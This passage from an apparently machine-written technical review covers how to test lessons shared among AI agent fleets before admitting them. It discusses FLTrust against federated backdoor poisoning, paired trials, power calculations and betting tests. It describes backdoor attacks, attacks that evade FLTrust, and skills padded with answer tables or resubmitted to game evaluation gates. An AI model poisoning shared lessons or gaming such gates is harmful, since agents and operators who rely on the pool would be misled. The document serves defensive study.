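The widest comparison is *SoK*, a 2025 benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (not the 2026 survey of the same name), which tested 17 defences against 15 attacks. FLTrust had the highest average accuracy under attacks on the updates themselves, at 92.0% on MNIST and 72.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.4% and 57.2% for plain averaging. It also did best when clients held different kinds of data. On MNIST, attacks through the training data, such as backdoors, had an average success rate of 18.8% against FLTrust. This was the lowest rate for any defence, but far above the 3% maximum that Cao and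 colleagues had found.

Zhang and colleagues attribute FLTrust's good results to its trusted data, which came from the same distribution as the clients' data. When *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) used SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, as the trusted data for MNIST, FLTrust's accuracy fell to 11.35%, close to random guessing, in several settings.

Other work has found weaknesses in the scoring. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) reports an attack that breaks FLTrust and five other defences by pushing the model in a consistent direction over many rounds. FLTrust scores each round separately, so it has no record that could reveal this pattern. *Secure-CHG* (2026) argues that cosine similarity stops separating honest from malicious clients late in training, when honest updates shrink towards random noise.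 Its analysis compares updates with the clients' average, but the server's update also shrinks as the model converges, so FLTrust probably has a similar problem.

### Limiting a backdoor without knowing its trigger

The trusted set in these tests contained no examples of the trigger, so the server could not observe the backdoor's effect. FLTrust still reduced the backdoor's success because it limits how much any client can change the model.

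In the attack that Cao and colleagues used, a malicious client adds the trigger to copies of some of its images, gives them the attacker's label and trains on them. It then multiplies its update by the number of clients, which was 100 in most tests. Plain averaging divides by the same number, so the change enters the model at full size. FLTrust's rescaling undoes the multiplication. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and all 100 have equal scores, the malicious clients supply a fifth of the step. Clients whose updates agree less with *g*₀ supply less than an equal share, and those with negative cosines supply nothing.

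Perifanis and Pavlidis measured this in a system where ten clients fine-tuned a model that recognises sketches. The malicious clients put a small white pattern on 20% of their training images and labelled them as donuts. They didn't enlarge their updates.

| Malicious clients | Backdoor success, plain averaging | Backdoor success, FLTrust | Malicious weight, plain averaging | Malicious weight, FLTrust |
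|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 21.9% | 1.8% | 34.3% | 18.2% |
| 5 of 10 | 31.3% | 4.0% | 50.1% | 26.6% |
| 10 of 10 | 54.7% | 50.2% | 100% | 100% |

FLTrust gave every client a positive score in every round, so it never excluded an attacker. The malicious clients' images were mostly clean, and their updates partly agreed with the server's. The backdoor's success fell by more than the malicious clients' weight did, which Perifanis and Pavlidis took as a sign that rescaling also helped. When every client was malicious, there were no honest updates to dilute the backdoor, and FLTrust offered almost no protection.

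They ran each setting only once, and their attackers didn't adapt to FLTrust. With five malicious clients, the backdoor was still getting stronger when training stopped after 50 rounds, so FLTrust had slowed it but not removed it. Under plain averaging, the backdoor lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 0.8 percentage points, so a test on clean images alone would not have revealed it.

Limiting a client's influence helps much less against a strong trigger. *When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, 2026) tested models that classify network traffic, typically with two malicious clients out of ten, and repeated each test six times. The trigger adds a fixed amount to some of the numbers that describe a connection, which makes the model label an attack as harmless. When the amount was 0.5, the backdoor succeeded 23% of the time under FLTrust and 40% with no defence. When it was 2 or more,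 the backdoor succeeded almost every time, with or without a defence. In a harsher test with a trigger of 5, it succeeded 93% of the time under FLTrust and 95% with no defence. The model can probably learn an obvious trigger even when malicious clients supply only a small part of each step. On another dataset, however, FLTrust reduced the success of a strong trigger from almost 100% to 59%.

Tusar and Sazid also tried giving the server the attacker's exact trigger. They added a check to their defence, RepGuard, that applied the trigger to trusted examples, and this cut the backdoor's success rate from 49% to 12%. A real server would rarely know the trigger, but the result shows how much a test improves when it includes the condition that causes the harm.

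### Why a gate for lessons has to measure behaviour

FLTrust compares the direction of each client's update with that of the server's update, without applying the client's update on its own to measure its effect. This works because, for a small step, the fall in loss on the trusted set is roughly the step's length times the steepness of the loss times the cosine of the angle between the step and the direction of steepest descent. Among small updates of equal length, FLTrust's cosine and Zeno's measured fall in loss should therefore give nearly the same ranking. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's runs, FLTrust took only about 6% longer than plain averaging.

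A sentence of advice has no direction or length in this sense. An operator could use a language model to turn each lesson into a vector, but such vectors mainly reflect a text's topic. "Delete the lock file and retry" and "never delete the lock file" would probably have similar vectors, although they lead an agent to do opposite things.

The operator could instead have its own agents write lessons from the trusted tasks, then admit only lessons that resemble those its agents wrote. This would be closer to FLTrust, but it would reject lessons on anything the trusted tasks don't cover, much as FLTrust gives no weight to the client that sent (4, −3). Much of a shared pool's value comes from lessons that the operator's own agents would not have written.

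A gate can still use a trusted set, as FLTrust does, and judge contributions against the operator's own reference regardless of what most contributors send. But the operator has to measure the lesson's effect on behaviour, as RONI did with emails, by running agents with and without it.

A gate also lacks FLTrust's limit on influence. In FLTrust, the server can give a doubtful update a tenth of the normal weight, and averaging it with honest updates from the same round dilutes it further. A text lesson can't be weighted this way. An agent that opens the lock-file lesson reads the whole instruction, and a hundred sound lessons on other subjects don't weaken it. The operator can limit how many agents receive the lesson, but that doesn't reduce its effect on those that do. If the trusted tasks fail to expose a harmful lesson, no averaging step will reduce the damage.

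## Testing a written lesson by running agents with and without it

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) was an early system that ran its lessons before storing them. Its agent plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft tools, and stores what it learns as short programs. For each new goal, such as making a stone shovel, the language model GPT-4 writes a program and the game runs it. A second instance of GPT-4 then judges from the state of the game whether the agent has reached the goal. If it has, the agent stores the program. If the agent is still stuck after four rounds, it moves on to another goal.

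This check runs the program only on the goal GPT-4 wrote it for, so it doesn't show how the program affects other tasks. It also includes no run without the program for comparison. Wang and colleagues tested the library as a whole by giving the agent four unfamiliar goals in a new world, three times each. With the library, the agent reached every goal every time, after an average of 18 to 21 rounds of prompting, depending on the goal. Without it, the averages were 26 to 36 rounds, and one attempt failed. But a library can do well on this test and still contain bad programs. The lock-file lesson would pass Voyager's check on individual programs because it had worked on the task it came from.

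*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists the checks that later systems run before storing a skill, including unit tests, model judges, formal proofs and human review. These checks can confirm that a skill works as written or reads sensibly, but not that agents do better with it.

### The gate step by step

1. The operator puts the new lesson in quarantine, where working agents can't read it, and records a fingerprint of its exact text.
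2. The operator selects held-out tasks on which the lesson should make a difference, and a few on which it shouldn't.
3. Agents attempt each task with the lesson and without it, in identical sandboxes, which are isolated copies of the task's files and software.
4. A verifier scores every attempt.
5. The operator applies a decision rule, fixed in advance, to the difference in scores.
6. If the lesson passes, the operator releases that exact version to the pool. An edited version has to start again from step 1.

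Chettupalli and Dingari set out the trials formally. If an agent attempts task *i* several times in each arm (with the lesson and without it), the paired difference is

*D*ᵢ = average score with the lesson − average score without it

and the measured lift over *n* tasks is (*D*₁ + … + *D*ₙ)/*n*. Because each difference compares attempts at the same task, it doesn't matter that some tasks are harder than others, which makes a small lift easier to detect.

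Chettupalli and Dingari record a skill's fingerprint before drawing the secret number that a program uses to generate fresh variants of the tasks. This order prevents the skill's author from tailoring it to the variants in the test. In their trials, the gate rejected a skill that they had filled with answers to public example tasks.

The two arms should differ only in the lesson. Chettupalli and Dingari run them in random order, share no memory or cached results between runs, and discard broken runs by the same rule in both arms. The choice of tools can also distort the comparison. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a benchmark for skills, gives each task a fixed set of tools, because an agent whose harness had more tools would need skills less and appear to benefit less from them.

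Both arms also have to run at about the same time, because the company that serves the model may change it. If an operator saves money by reusing months-old results from runs without a lesson, and agents have improved since then, the improvement will look like an effect of the new lesson. In Chettupalli and Dingari's simulations, a stale baseline led the gate to admit useless skills 65% to 99% of the time, under every decision rule they tried.

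The operator should keep the test results with the lesson. *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of skill libraries, recommends storing the reason why each skill was admitted so that maintainers can later revise, demote or remove it.

### The lock-file lesson in the gate

Suppose the operator has ten held-out database tasks. In each, an agent must import records into a database that a crashed program has left locked. Agents attempt each task three times with the lesson and three times without it, for a total of 60 runs. The verifier checks that the database opens and contains the new records.

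Without the lesson, some agents wait for the lock until they run out of time, and 20 of the 30 attempts pass. Agents with the lesson delete the lock and carry on, and 29 of 30 attempts pass. The pass rate rises by 30 percentage points and no task gets worse, so the gate releases the lesson to the whole fleet.

The measurement is correct for these tasks, because every lock in them is stale.

### Decision rules in three systems from 2026

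The decision rule varies considerably across three recent systems. *SkillSpec* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) first improves a skill's content and then reorganises it, with a different test for each phase. *MedSkill-E²* (Hua, Wei and colleagues, 2026) revises skills for medical tasks. In *Teaching the Harness* (Liu and Wu, 2026), a strong model studies a weaker one and writes skills to suit it.

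| System | Tasks and runs | Compared with | Admits a candidate if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, content | Whole validation set, two or three runs | Current skill on the same tasks | Net gain is at least three tasks over all runs, and no run shows a net loss |
| Chen and colleagues, organisation | Fixed selection set, one run | Current skill's stored score | Accuracy is higher |
| Hua and colleagues | 10 to 18 tasks per skill, three runs each | Original skill on the same tasks | Average score is higher |
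| Liu and Wu | One to four matching tasks, one run each | No skills at all | Average change is above zero |

Each of these systems rejects a candidate that merely does no harm. A gate that checked only for harm would admit many useless lessons, since a lesson that no agent opens has no effect and would pass. Useless lessons fill up the catalogue that agents search, and some may do harm in situations the tasks don't cover.

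Requiring an improvement creates a different problem, because it can keep out useful warnings. One example is the lesson "before deleting a lock file, check that the process that created it has stopped". On the ten tasks above, agents that already delete stale locks would make one extra check and get the same result. Unless the warning also prompts other agents to delete the lock, its lift is zero and it fails every rule in the table. The gate would then have admitted the dangerous lesson but rejected the warning that makes it safe. An operator who wants warnings in the pool needs either tasks that include the danger or a separate way to admit them, such as human review.

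A positive lift doesn't prove the advice is sound. Chettupalli and Dingari's gate admitted one placebo, a skill they had not expected to help, because agents happened to do better with it.

Every rule in the table also relies on a total or an average, which can hide tasks that got worse. On a test of 1,400 questions, reorganising one of Chen and colleagues' skills corrected 58 wrong answers but made 52 right ones wrong, for a net gain of six. Some of those changes were probably due to chance, since each version ran only once.

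The same thing could happen with the lock-file lesson even if, in one of the ten trusted tasks, another process were still writing. Suppose agents without the lesson wait for that process and pass all three attempts, while agents with the lesson corrupt the data and fail all three. If passes on the other nine tasks rise from 18 to 26 out of 27, the total still rises from 21 to 26 out of 30, or about 17 percentage points. The operator therefore also needs to check individual tasks and hold back any lesson that turns reliable passes into reliable failures.

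### The right baseline

Liu and Wu test each candidate alone against an empty library. This is simple, but it ignores the lessons that agents already have, so a candidate that only rewords an existing lesson scores as if its benefit were new. In their system, an admitted skill can also replace a general one in the same category, although the two were never compared directly. They do test the finished library as a whole, which would reveal a large loss but not which replacement caused it.

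In *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) give another reason to avoid an empty baseline. They argue that it credits a skill both for its content and for the mere fact that there is a skill to find. Their system, developed at NVIDIA, instead keeps a fixed set of other skills in both arms and adds or removes only the one under test. They can also run the test with no other skills. The difference between the two lifts shows how much the skill gains or loses when agents have to pick it out from others.

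For a shared pool, the natural baseline is the current pool. One group of agents gets all the current lessons, and the other gets those plus the new one. The result applies to that pool and may change as other lessons are added or removed.

Chen and colleagues compare candidates with the current skill, which avoids the problem of the empty library. But in the second phase, they reuse the current skill's stored score instead of running it again. They keep the tasks and the random seed fixed, but that would not protect the comparison from a change in the model, the problem Chettupalli and Dingari describe.

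### What a verifier can score

A verifier works best when a program can check the result. *SkillBuffBench* uses three kinds of check. The first compares numbers in the agent's output with a reference solution, within a stated tolerance. The second scores predictions against outcomes the agent has not seen. The third checks that the required files exist and that the agent's report makes only claims the evidence supports, which sometimes means declining to reach a conclusion.

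The verifier needs testing too. Li and colleagues accept a task only if a reference solution passes all its checks, which shows that the task is solvable and that the verifier accepts at least one correct answer. This doesn't show that the verifier rejects wrong answers, which an operator could test by also running it on some deliberately bad solutions.

A verifier can miss damage to anything it doesn't check. In the lock-file tasks, it checks for the newly imported records. If a second process were writing to the same database and lost its data, the verifier would miss this unless it also checked that process's records. Hua and colleagues score only the final answer, which suits a medical calculation but would be risky for an agent that can delete files.

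A single pass-or-fail verdict also discards information. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) points out that a skill can change which requirements an agent meets without changing the verdict. If an agent meets two of a task's five requirements without the skill and four with it, both attempts fail. Scoring each requirement would show the improvement, or a similar decline.

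Some results need judgement. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026), a language model reads the agent's solution and logs and scores them against written criteria for whether the agent achieved the goal and whether it followed instructions. The goal criteria matter more when deciding whether to admit a lesson, because an agent can follow a bad lesson perfectly.

Kevin and colleagues average six measures, including whether the agent opened and used the expected skill. An agent without that skill can't open it, so part of the measured lift is credit for using the skill. Across 947 pairs of runs, the average lift was 0.213 on all six measures and 0.180 on the two that concern the outcome. A gate should use the outcome measures. The others can help explain a result, and one of them, a search of the logs for destructive commands and leaked secrets, could alert a reviewer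 to damage that the final answer doesn't reveal.

*Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) notes that the operator also has to trust, maintain and version-control the verifiers. A faulty verifier can admit bad lessons, which can then mislead agents.

### Loading the lesson as agents would find it

The simplest way to run the trial is to paste the lesson into the prompt, but working agents often have to find a lesson and decide to open it. Hua and colleagues measured the effect of this difference with nine models, each in two harnesses. The agents answered 19.4% of tasks correctly without a skill, 38.4% with a skill available in the usual way, and 82.3% when the prompt included an instruction to read and apply it.

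The typical gap is probably much smaller, because Hua and colleagues chose tasks that an agent had solved when told to use the skill but failed when left to use it on its own. Still, an operator who tested a lesson by pasting it in could greatly overestimate its value to the fleet.

Much of the difference came from whether agents opened the skill. In the usual set-up, they opened it in 12% of runs in the Claude Code harness and 65% in Codex. In a separate experiment, Hua and colleagues rewrote only the short catalogue descriptions of some skills. Agents then opened those skills in every run, up from 62%, and accuracy rose from 53% to 97%. The description is therefore part of the lesson, so the fingerprint in step 1 has to cover it.

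Liu and Wu found that the best way to deliver skills depends on the model. One small model, Qwen3-8B, never chose a skill in 120 runs and so gained nothing, but it gained 15 points when the harness supplied the skills. Another, Qwen2.5-7B, gained 8.3 points when it chose its own skills and lost 14.2 points when it received the whole library at once. The trial should therefore use the fleet's own models, harness and delivery method.

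Forcing agents to read the lesson can still reveal harm. A harmful lesson will look harmless if no agent opens it during the trial, but a later change to the model or the harness may lead agents to open it. An operator could measure the benefit with the usual set-up and add some runs with forced reading to check for harm.

### Lessons with no matching task

Liu and Wu's system rejects any candidate lesson that has no matching task. This is the only sensible verdict from a paired trial, because if none of the tasks involves the lesson's subject, the two arms differ only by chance. A rule that requires agents to do no worse with the lesson would then usually admit it, and a rule that requires an improvement would admit it only by luck.

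Having one matching task is not much better. Liu and Wu could examine the full text of 22 learned skills from their main experiment, and 11 of these had entered the library based on a single task, run once with the skill and once without it.

For some lessons, the operator can't build a suitable task. *SkillsVote* (2026), a system that manages skill collections, screens each skill to see whether it can run in a sandbox. Some skills depend on real outside services, and a simulated service would leave out what matters about those skills. A lesson about how a particular supplier's ordering system behaves under heavy load probably has this problem. The operator can keep such a lesson in quarantine, ask an expert to review it, or restrict it to the team that produced it.

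Tasks on other subjects can still expose some harm. Liu and Wu run each candidate on up to two tasks from other categories, and record the result but don't use it in the decision. Kevin and colleagues include requests that a skill should not handle, to catch skills that agents use too readily. Such tasks can give a reason to reject a lesson, but they can't show that it helps with its own subject.

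### The cost of testing a lesson

The cost of one test is

cost per lesson = tasks × repeats × 2 arms × cost per run

Testing the lock-file lesson takes 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 runs, which cost $12 at an assumed 20 cents each. If one in every thousand of the fleet's million daily tasks produced a lesson, testing every lesson would cost $12,000 a day. If ordinary tasks also cost 20 cents each, the fleet already costs $200,000 a day to run, so testing would add 6%.

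Published costs are lower, mainly because the tasks are short and the models are cheap. Chettupalli and Dingari tested five mathematics skills for $6.58 in total and rejected them all. A coding task that takes an agent several hours would cost far more than 20 cents. A fleet that uses several models also has to repeat the test on each, so Kevin and colleagues multiply the number of runs by the number of agents. With three models, the lock-file test would need 180 runs and cost $36.

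An operator who tests many lessons on the same tasks on the same day could compare them all against one baseline set of runs without a lesson. Testing 20 lessons would then take 21 sets of runs instead of 40. But if the baseline runs went unusually poorly, all 20 lessons would look better than they are.

Checks that take less work than the trials can remove only some candidates beforehand. Of 145 skills that Kevin and colleagues examined, 94.5% passed an automatic check of their structure and 86.2% passed a review by a language model. The scores from the two checks had a rank correlation of only 0.14, where 1 would mean they put the skills in the same order. Most of the work therefore depends on the number of tasks and repeats. Thirty attempts in each arm may be too few for a reliable verdict.

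## How many test runs a reliable verdict needs

Suppose agents pass 7.5% of tasks only with a lesson and 12.5% only without it. The lesson then changes the outcome on 20% of tasks and lowers the pass rate by 5 percentage points. To detect that harm reliably, an operator needs roughly 490 tasks, each attempted once with the lesson and once without it, whereas the lock-file test had ten.

### The power calculation

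For each task, the paired difference *D* is 1 if the agent passes only with the lesson, −1 if it passes only without it, and 0 if the outcome is the same. The average of *D* is −0.05. Since *D*² is 1 on the 20% of tasks that change and 0 on the rest, the variance of *D* is

σ² = 0.20 − (−0.05)² = 0.1975

and the standard deviation σ is 0.444.

The operator then chooses two error rates. At a one-sided 5% level, the test wrongly condemns a harmless lesson at most 5% of the time. With 80% power, it catches a lesson this harmful 80% of the time. On a normal curve, these choices correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard errors. The standard formula, which Chettupalli and Dingari use to plan a test of fixed size, gives

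*n* = ((1.645 + 0.842) × σ / 0.05)² = (2.487 × 0.444 / 0.05)² ≈ 488

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of tasks. The table keeps the other assumptions and prices each run at 20 cents, as before.

| Fall in pass rate | Paired tasks needed | Cost per lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 25 | $10 |
| 10 points | 118 | $47 |
| 5 points | 489 | $196 |
| 2.5 points | 1,973 | $789 |
| 1 point | 12,360 | $4,944 |

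A fleet that tested a thousand lessons a day with 489 pairs each would spend about $196,000 a day on testing, almost as much as the $200,000 it spends on its ordinary work.

With only 30 separate tasks, a test for harm would detect the 5-point loss about 15% of the time. A gate that admitted any lesson whose average at least matched the baseline would admit this harmful lesson about a third of the time. Requiring a significant improvement would cut that to about 1%, but would also reject about 85% of lessons that raise the pass rate by 5 points. An operator who requires a significant improvement can therefore reject most harmful lessons with few runs, and needs more runs mainly to avoid rejecting helpful ones.

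Only tasks whose outcome changes provide evidence about whether a lesson helps, and a small test has few of them. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for edits to an agent's skills that counts wins and losses and compares them with coin flips. Five wins and three losses are not enough to accept an edit, since a fair coin gives at least five heads in eight flips 36% of the time. Eight wins with no losses would be enough, because a fair coin gives eight heads only 0.4% of the time.

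Small differences between models can be hard to detect even with large benchmarks. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined seven comparisons in which two models scored within 2 points of each other. In six, the difference was not significant under any of four statistical tests. In the seventh, one test gave a p-value of 0.049 and another gave 0.054, on either side of the usual 0.05 limit, so an operator who picked the test after seeing the results could get either verdict.

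### More tasks or more attempts

The lock-file test ran each task three times in each arm, so its 30 attempts gave a less precise average than 30 separate tasks would have. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) divides the variance of an average score into a part that comes from which tasks are included and a part that comes from luck within each task. Repeating a task reduces only the second part. In Miller's example, where the chance of passing is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, two attempts per task cut the variance by a third compared with one, and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

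Running each task more than once can still be worthwhile when tasks are hard to build. In simulations by Chettupalli and Dingari, a test designed to detect a 10-point lift needed 137 tasks with one attempt per task in each arm, or 50 tasks with three. The total number of runs rose only slightly, from 274 to 300.

Similar tasks provide less evidence than the same number of independent tasks. Miller found that on a reading test where many questions share a passage, the true standard error was about three times the one calculated by treating every question as independent. Ten lock-file tasks that differ only in the database name may provide an amount of evidence closer to that of one task than of ten independent tasks.

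An agent's results on the same task can vary considerably by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. The pass rates of an agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. One agent with a 34.4% pass rate had a 52.9% chance of passing a task at least once in five attempts and a 15.5% chance of passing it every time. It would therefore get mixed results on about 37% of tasks. Some of the changed outcomes in any paired trial are thus due to chance rather than the lesson.

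Setting the model's temperature to zero, which is supposed to make it choose the same words every time, did not remove this variation. Small differences in computation still made runs diverge. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between tasks.

The number of runs needed also depends on what the operator wants to know. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that, on a single coding task, detecting a model upgrade would take about 21 runs of each version, and telling different coding agents apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each.

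### Stopping when the results look good

All these figures assume that the operator fixes the number of tasks in advance and checks the result once. An operator who instead checks as the runs come in, and stops as soon as the lesson looks good, is more likely to admit a useless lesson, because each check is another chance for it to be ahead by luck.

Chettupalli and Dingari simulated testing skills that had no effect or did slight harm. They repeated a t-test, a standard test of whether an average difference is above zero, after every new task variant from the tenth onwards, up to 600. The test was supposed to admit these skills 5% of the time, but it admitted them 20.0% to 34.5% of the time, depending on the simulated conditions. Checking a 95% confidence interval after every ten variants admitted them 9.7% to 19.9% of the time.

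The next table gives the share of useless skills that four rules admitted, first in the basic simulation and then when the runs without the skill came from an older, weaker version of the model.

| Rule | Both arms run together | Stored baseline from an older model |
|---|---|---|
| t-test at a planned size | 4.9% | 65.4% |
| t-test after every variant | 32.0% | 98.7% |
| 95% interval every ten variants | 18.1% | 96.8% |
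| Betting test | 2.7% | 66.3% |

The betting test lets the operator stop at any time, and its error guarantee held when both arms ran together. When the baseline was stored runs from an older model, the test failed about as badly as the ordinary t-test, because the newer model really did score higher than those runs.

Less obvious faults had smaller effects. When the model changed partway through testing, but only in the skill arm, the betting test admitted 15.5% of useless skills. When the operator threw out a fifth of the skill arm's failures as if they were software crashes, the betting test admitted 9.9%. The second mistake is easy to make because agent runs often crash, so the operator has to decide what counts as a crash before the test.

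### Testing many lessons

Even if a test admits only 5% of useless lessons, they can make up about half of what enters the pool when few of the lessons tested are useful. Suppose a fleet tests 1,000 lessons a day, of which 940 are useless and 60 are useful, and the test catches 80% of the useful ones. It will admit 48 useful lessons and about 47 useless ones.

Chettupalli and Dingari got nearly the same answer when they simulated a library in which 94% of skills had no effect, a share they took from Han and colleagues' results. With an ordinary fixed-size test, 52% of the admitted skills had no effect. A stricter procedure that controlled errors across the whole library reduced that share to 0%, but it needed 23,702 agent runs for each useful skill it admitted, compared with 5,768 for the ordinary test. At 20 cents a run, each useful skill would cost about $4,700 instead of $1,200. Nearly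 all of that money is spent testing skills that have no effect, which is a good reason to discard weak candidates before the trials.

Agents that edit themselves have the same problem. In *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), small language models revised their own instructions and kept any change that raised their score on 40 test problems. In one experiment where no large improvement was available, the agents still adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of these gave no benefit on fresh problems. The weakest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points. When changes had to pass a betting test instead, the agents adopted fewer than one per run on average.

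### Resubmitting until something passes

An author whose skill fails can edit it slightly and submit it again. In simulations by Chettupalli and Dingari, a useless skill had a roughly 2.7% chance of passing each betting test, a 12.7% chance of being admitted within five attempts, and a 42.4% chance within 20.

Shrinking the error allowance with each attempt reduced the last figure to 2.4%. The first attempt gets an allowance of 2.19%, the second 0.72%, the third 0.38% and the tenth about 0.05%. The allowances for all possible attempts add up to 5%, so the chance that a useless version is ever admitted can't exceed 5%, however many attempts the author makes. But later attempts need stronger evidence, even when an honest author finds the right wording on the tenth try.

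This can happen even if every agent in a fleet is honest. If a thousand agents meet the same locked database, many may submit the same lesson in different words. To apply the smaller allowances, the operator has to recognise these as attempts at one lesson. Chettupalli and Dingari link submissions by author, type of task and similarity of text. The author is less useful for this in a fleet, since different agents can submit the same idea independently.

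### A betting test worked by hand

The betting test comes from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020). The operator starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets repeatedly against the hypothesis that the lesson is useless. Wealth tends to rise if the lesson helps, but it is not expected to grow if the lesson is useless, because the bets are then fair or unfavourable. The operator admits the lesson when wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the error allowance, so an allowance of 5% requires a wealth of 20.

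With one attempt in each arm, each variant multiplies wealth by

1 + λ × *D*/2

where λ is the size of the bet. With a constant bet of λ = ½, a win multiplies wealth by 1.25, a loss multiplies it by 0.75, and a tie leaves it unchanged.

| Record, with any number of ties | Wealth | Admit at 20? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 wins | 9.3 | No |
| 13 wins | 18.2 | No |
| 14 wins | 22.7 | Yes |
| 14 wins, 1 loss | 17.1 | No |
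| 15 wins, 1 loss | 21.3 | Yes |

Fourteen wins without a loss are therefore enough, and each loss takes a little more than one extra win to offset. Ties use up runs without affecting the verdict, so if a lesson helps on one variant in five and never hurts, the operator needs about 70 variants to get 14 wins.

The operator may check wealth after every variant and stop whenever it reaches 20, because at most 5% of useless lessons can be expected to ever reach that level. Suppose 1,000 useless lessons each start with a wealth of 1. Fair bets keep their expected total at 1,000, no matter when each one stops. If more than 50 were expected to reach 20 and stop there, the expected wealth of those lessons alone would exceed 1,000, which is impossible.

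The argument requires each variant to be a fair bet regardless of the earlier results. Chettupalli and Dingari give an extreme case in which a single coin toss decides whether the skill wins every variant in a test or loses every one. The skill's average effect is zero, but it reaches 14 straight wins half the time. A milder version could occur in a fleet if all the variants ran on one faulty server that happened to favour one arm.

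The number of runs needed also depends on the size of the bet. ZayxShawn's version multiplies wealth by 1.5 for a win and by 0.5 for a loss, so it can admit a change after eight straight wins, but a loss takes away more wealth. The gate that Chettupalli and Dingari recommend spreads its starting wealth over many bet sizes, because nobody knows in advance which one suits the lesson. It can admit a skill after seven straight wins.

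The betting test also needs many variants to detect a small effect. If a lesson wins on 12.5% of variants and loses on 7.5%, a constant bet of ½ is the best choice, but wealth still grows by only about 0.6% per variant. Wealth takes roughly 490 variants on average to reach 20, about as many as the fixed test needed for an effect of the same size.

### Chettupalli and Dingari's gate

Chettupalli and Dingari's full gate combines the betting test with safeguards against the other problems. They designed it for public registries, where authors submit skills for anyone to use.

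1. **Fix the skill.** The registry logs a fingerprint of the skill's exact text.
2. **Fix the test.** The examiner draws a secret number and logs a fingerprint of it, together with the rules of the test. A public source of random numbers then publishes a value that nobody could have known beforehand. The secret and the public value together determine the hidden variants, which a program generates.
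3. **Run the trials.** An agent attempts each variant with and without the skill at the same time, and the betting test updates its wealth. The gate admits the skill if wealth reaches the threshold.
4. **Stop hopeless tests.** A second bet runs alongside the first and gains when the skill's lift appears to be below 5 points. If that wealth reaches 10, the gate rejects the skill for futility. It also rejects any skill that hasn't passed after a set number of variants, usually 600.
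5. **Publish the record.** The examiner reveals the secret and releases the transcripts, so that anyone can regenerate the variants, regrade the answers and recompute the decision.

The order of the first two steps constrains the examiner as well as the author. Because the public value comes late, the examiner can't choose variants that favour a particular verdict. An operator testing its own agents' lessons may not need this protection, but hidden variants are still useful.

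The threshold in step 3 depends on the smaller of two error allowances. One covers repeated attempts at the same skill, and the other covers the whole library. The library allowance shrinks as the registry runs more tests and grows with each admission, because a larger number of admitted skills can include a few more errors without raising the proportion of mistakes. The first test in a new registry has an allowance of 2.19%, so wealth must reach about 46 instead of 20. After 50 tests, the library allowance is almost always the smaller one, and protection against resubmission then adds less than 0.5% to the number of runs needed to test a helpful skill.

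The futility stop saves a lot of money, since most candidates may be useless. In simulations, it reduced the average number of variants used to test a useless skill from 570 to 362.

Verifying the record of a test of 600 variants took 0.05 seconds on a laptop. In the live trials, verification failed after Chettupalli and Dingari altered a single recorded grade. But the record can't prove that the transcripts came from the model named in it, and hiding the variants doesn't help if an examiner leaks the secret to an author.

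A skill could also contain a copy of the program that generates the variants, or a method that solves them all. Chettupalli and Dingari found that automatic checks caught every answer table they planted, even encoded ones, but none of the skills that contained the generator's code. They suggest reviewing the skill's text as well.

### How many variants the gate needs

The amount of data required for the gate depends on how much the lesson improves performance. Chettupalli and Dingari simulated tests with one attempt in each arm and tuned each method to the same statistical power.

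| True lift | Power | Fixed test | Betting test, helpful skill | Betting test, useless skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 80% | 137 | 148 | 227 |
| 10 points | 95% | 239 | 167 | 313 |
| 16.6 points | 80% | 55 | 57 | 97 |
| 16.6 points | 95% | 96 | 64 | 147 |

The figures are average numbers of variants. For a helpful skill, the betting test, which can stop at any time, needs only slightly more variants at 80% power and fewer at 95%. It always needs more for a useless skill.

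Chettupalli and Dingari also resampled the results that Li and colleagues had released to estimate how many variants real skills would need. Certifying the median helpful skill would take 56 variants at the ordinary 5% level, or 135 with an error limit strict enough for the whole library of 87 skills. With the 18 paired results per skill in the released data, the betting test admitted 17 skills when it controlled errors for each test separately, and an average of 2.4 when it controlled them across the library.

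The estimates of 56 and 135 are probably too low. The calculation treats the 18 results as variants of one task, though they come from different combinations of model and harness. It also includes only skills that had already shown a positive lift, in some cases by chance. When Chettupalli and Dingari chose skills using half of the combinations, the median number of variants needed with the strict allowance was 75 when estimated on that same half and 109 when estimated on the other half.

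Han and colleagues' data are even sparser, with ten pairs for each skill in each set-up. No skill reached a wealth of 20 in any set-up, and the highest was 7.6. Five of the 392 combinations of skill and set-up had passed Han and colleagues' own test for a benefit, but none survived a correction for the number of tests. The same skills showed an average lift of 7.9 points in the other set-ups, so the five results were not simply flukes, but the evidence was too weak to certify them individually.

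A program that generates tasks can supply hundreds of variants per lesson, which a fixed collection of a few dozen tasks can't. For the lock-file lesson, it could vary the database, the records and the way the earlier program crashed. This works best for narrow, regular tasks. It would be much harder to write a program that invents hundreds of realistic software projects, each with a reliable verifier. The live trials used nothing that complicated.

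### Live trials on two models

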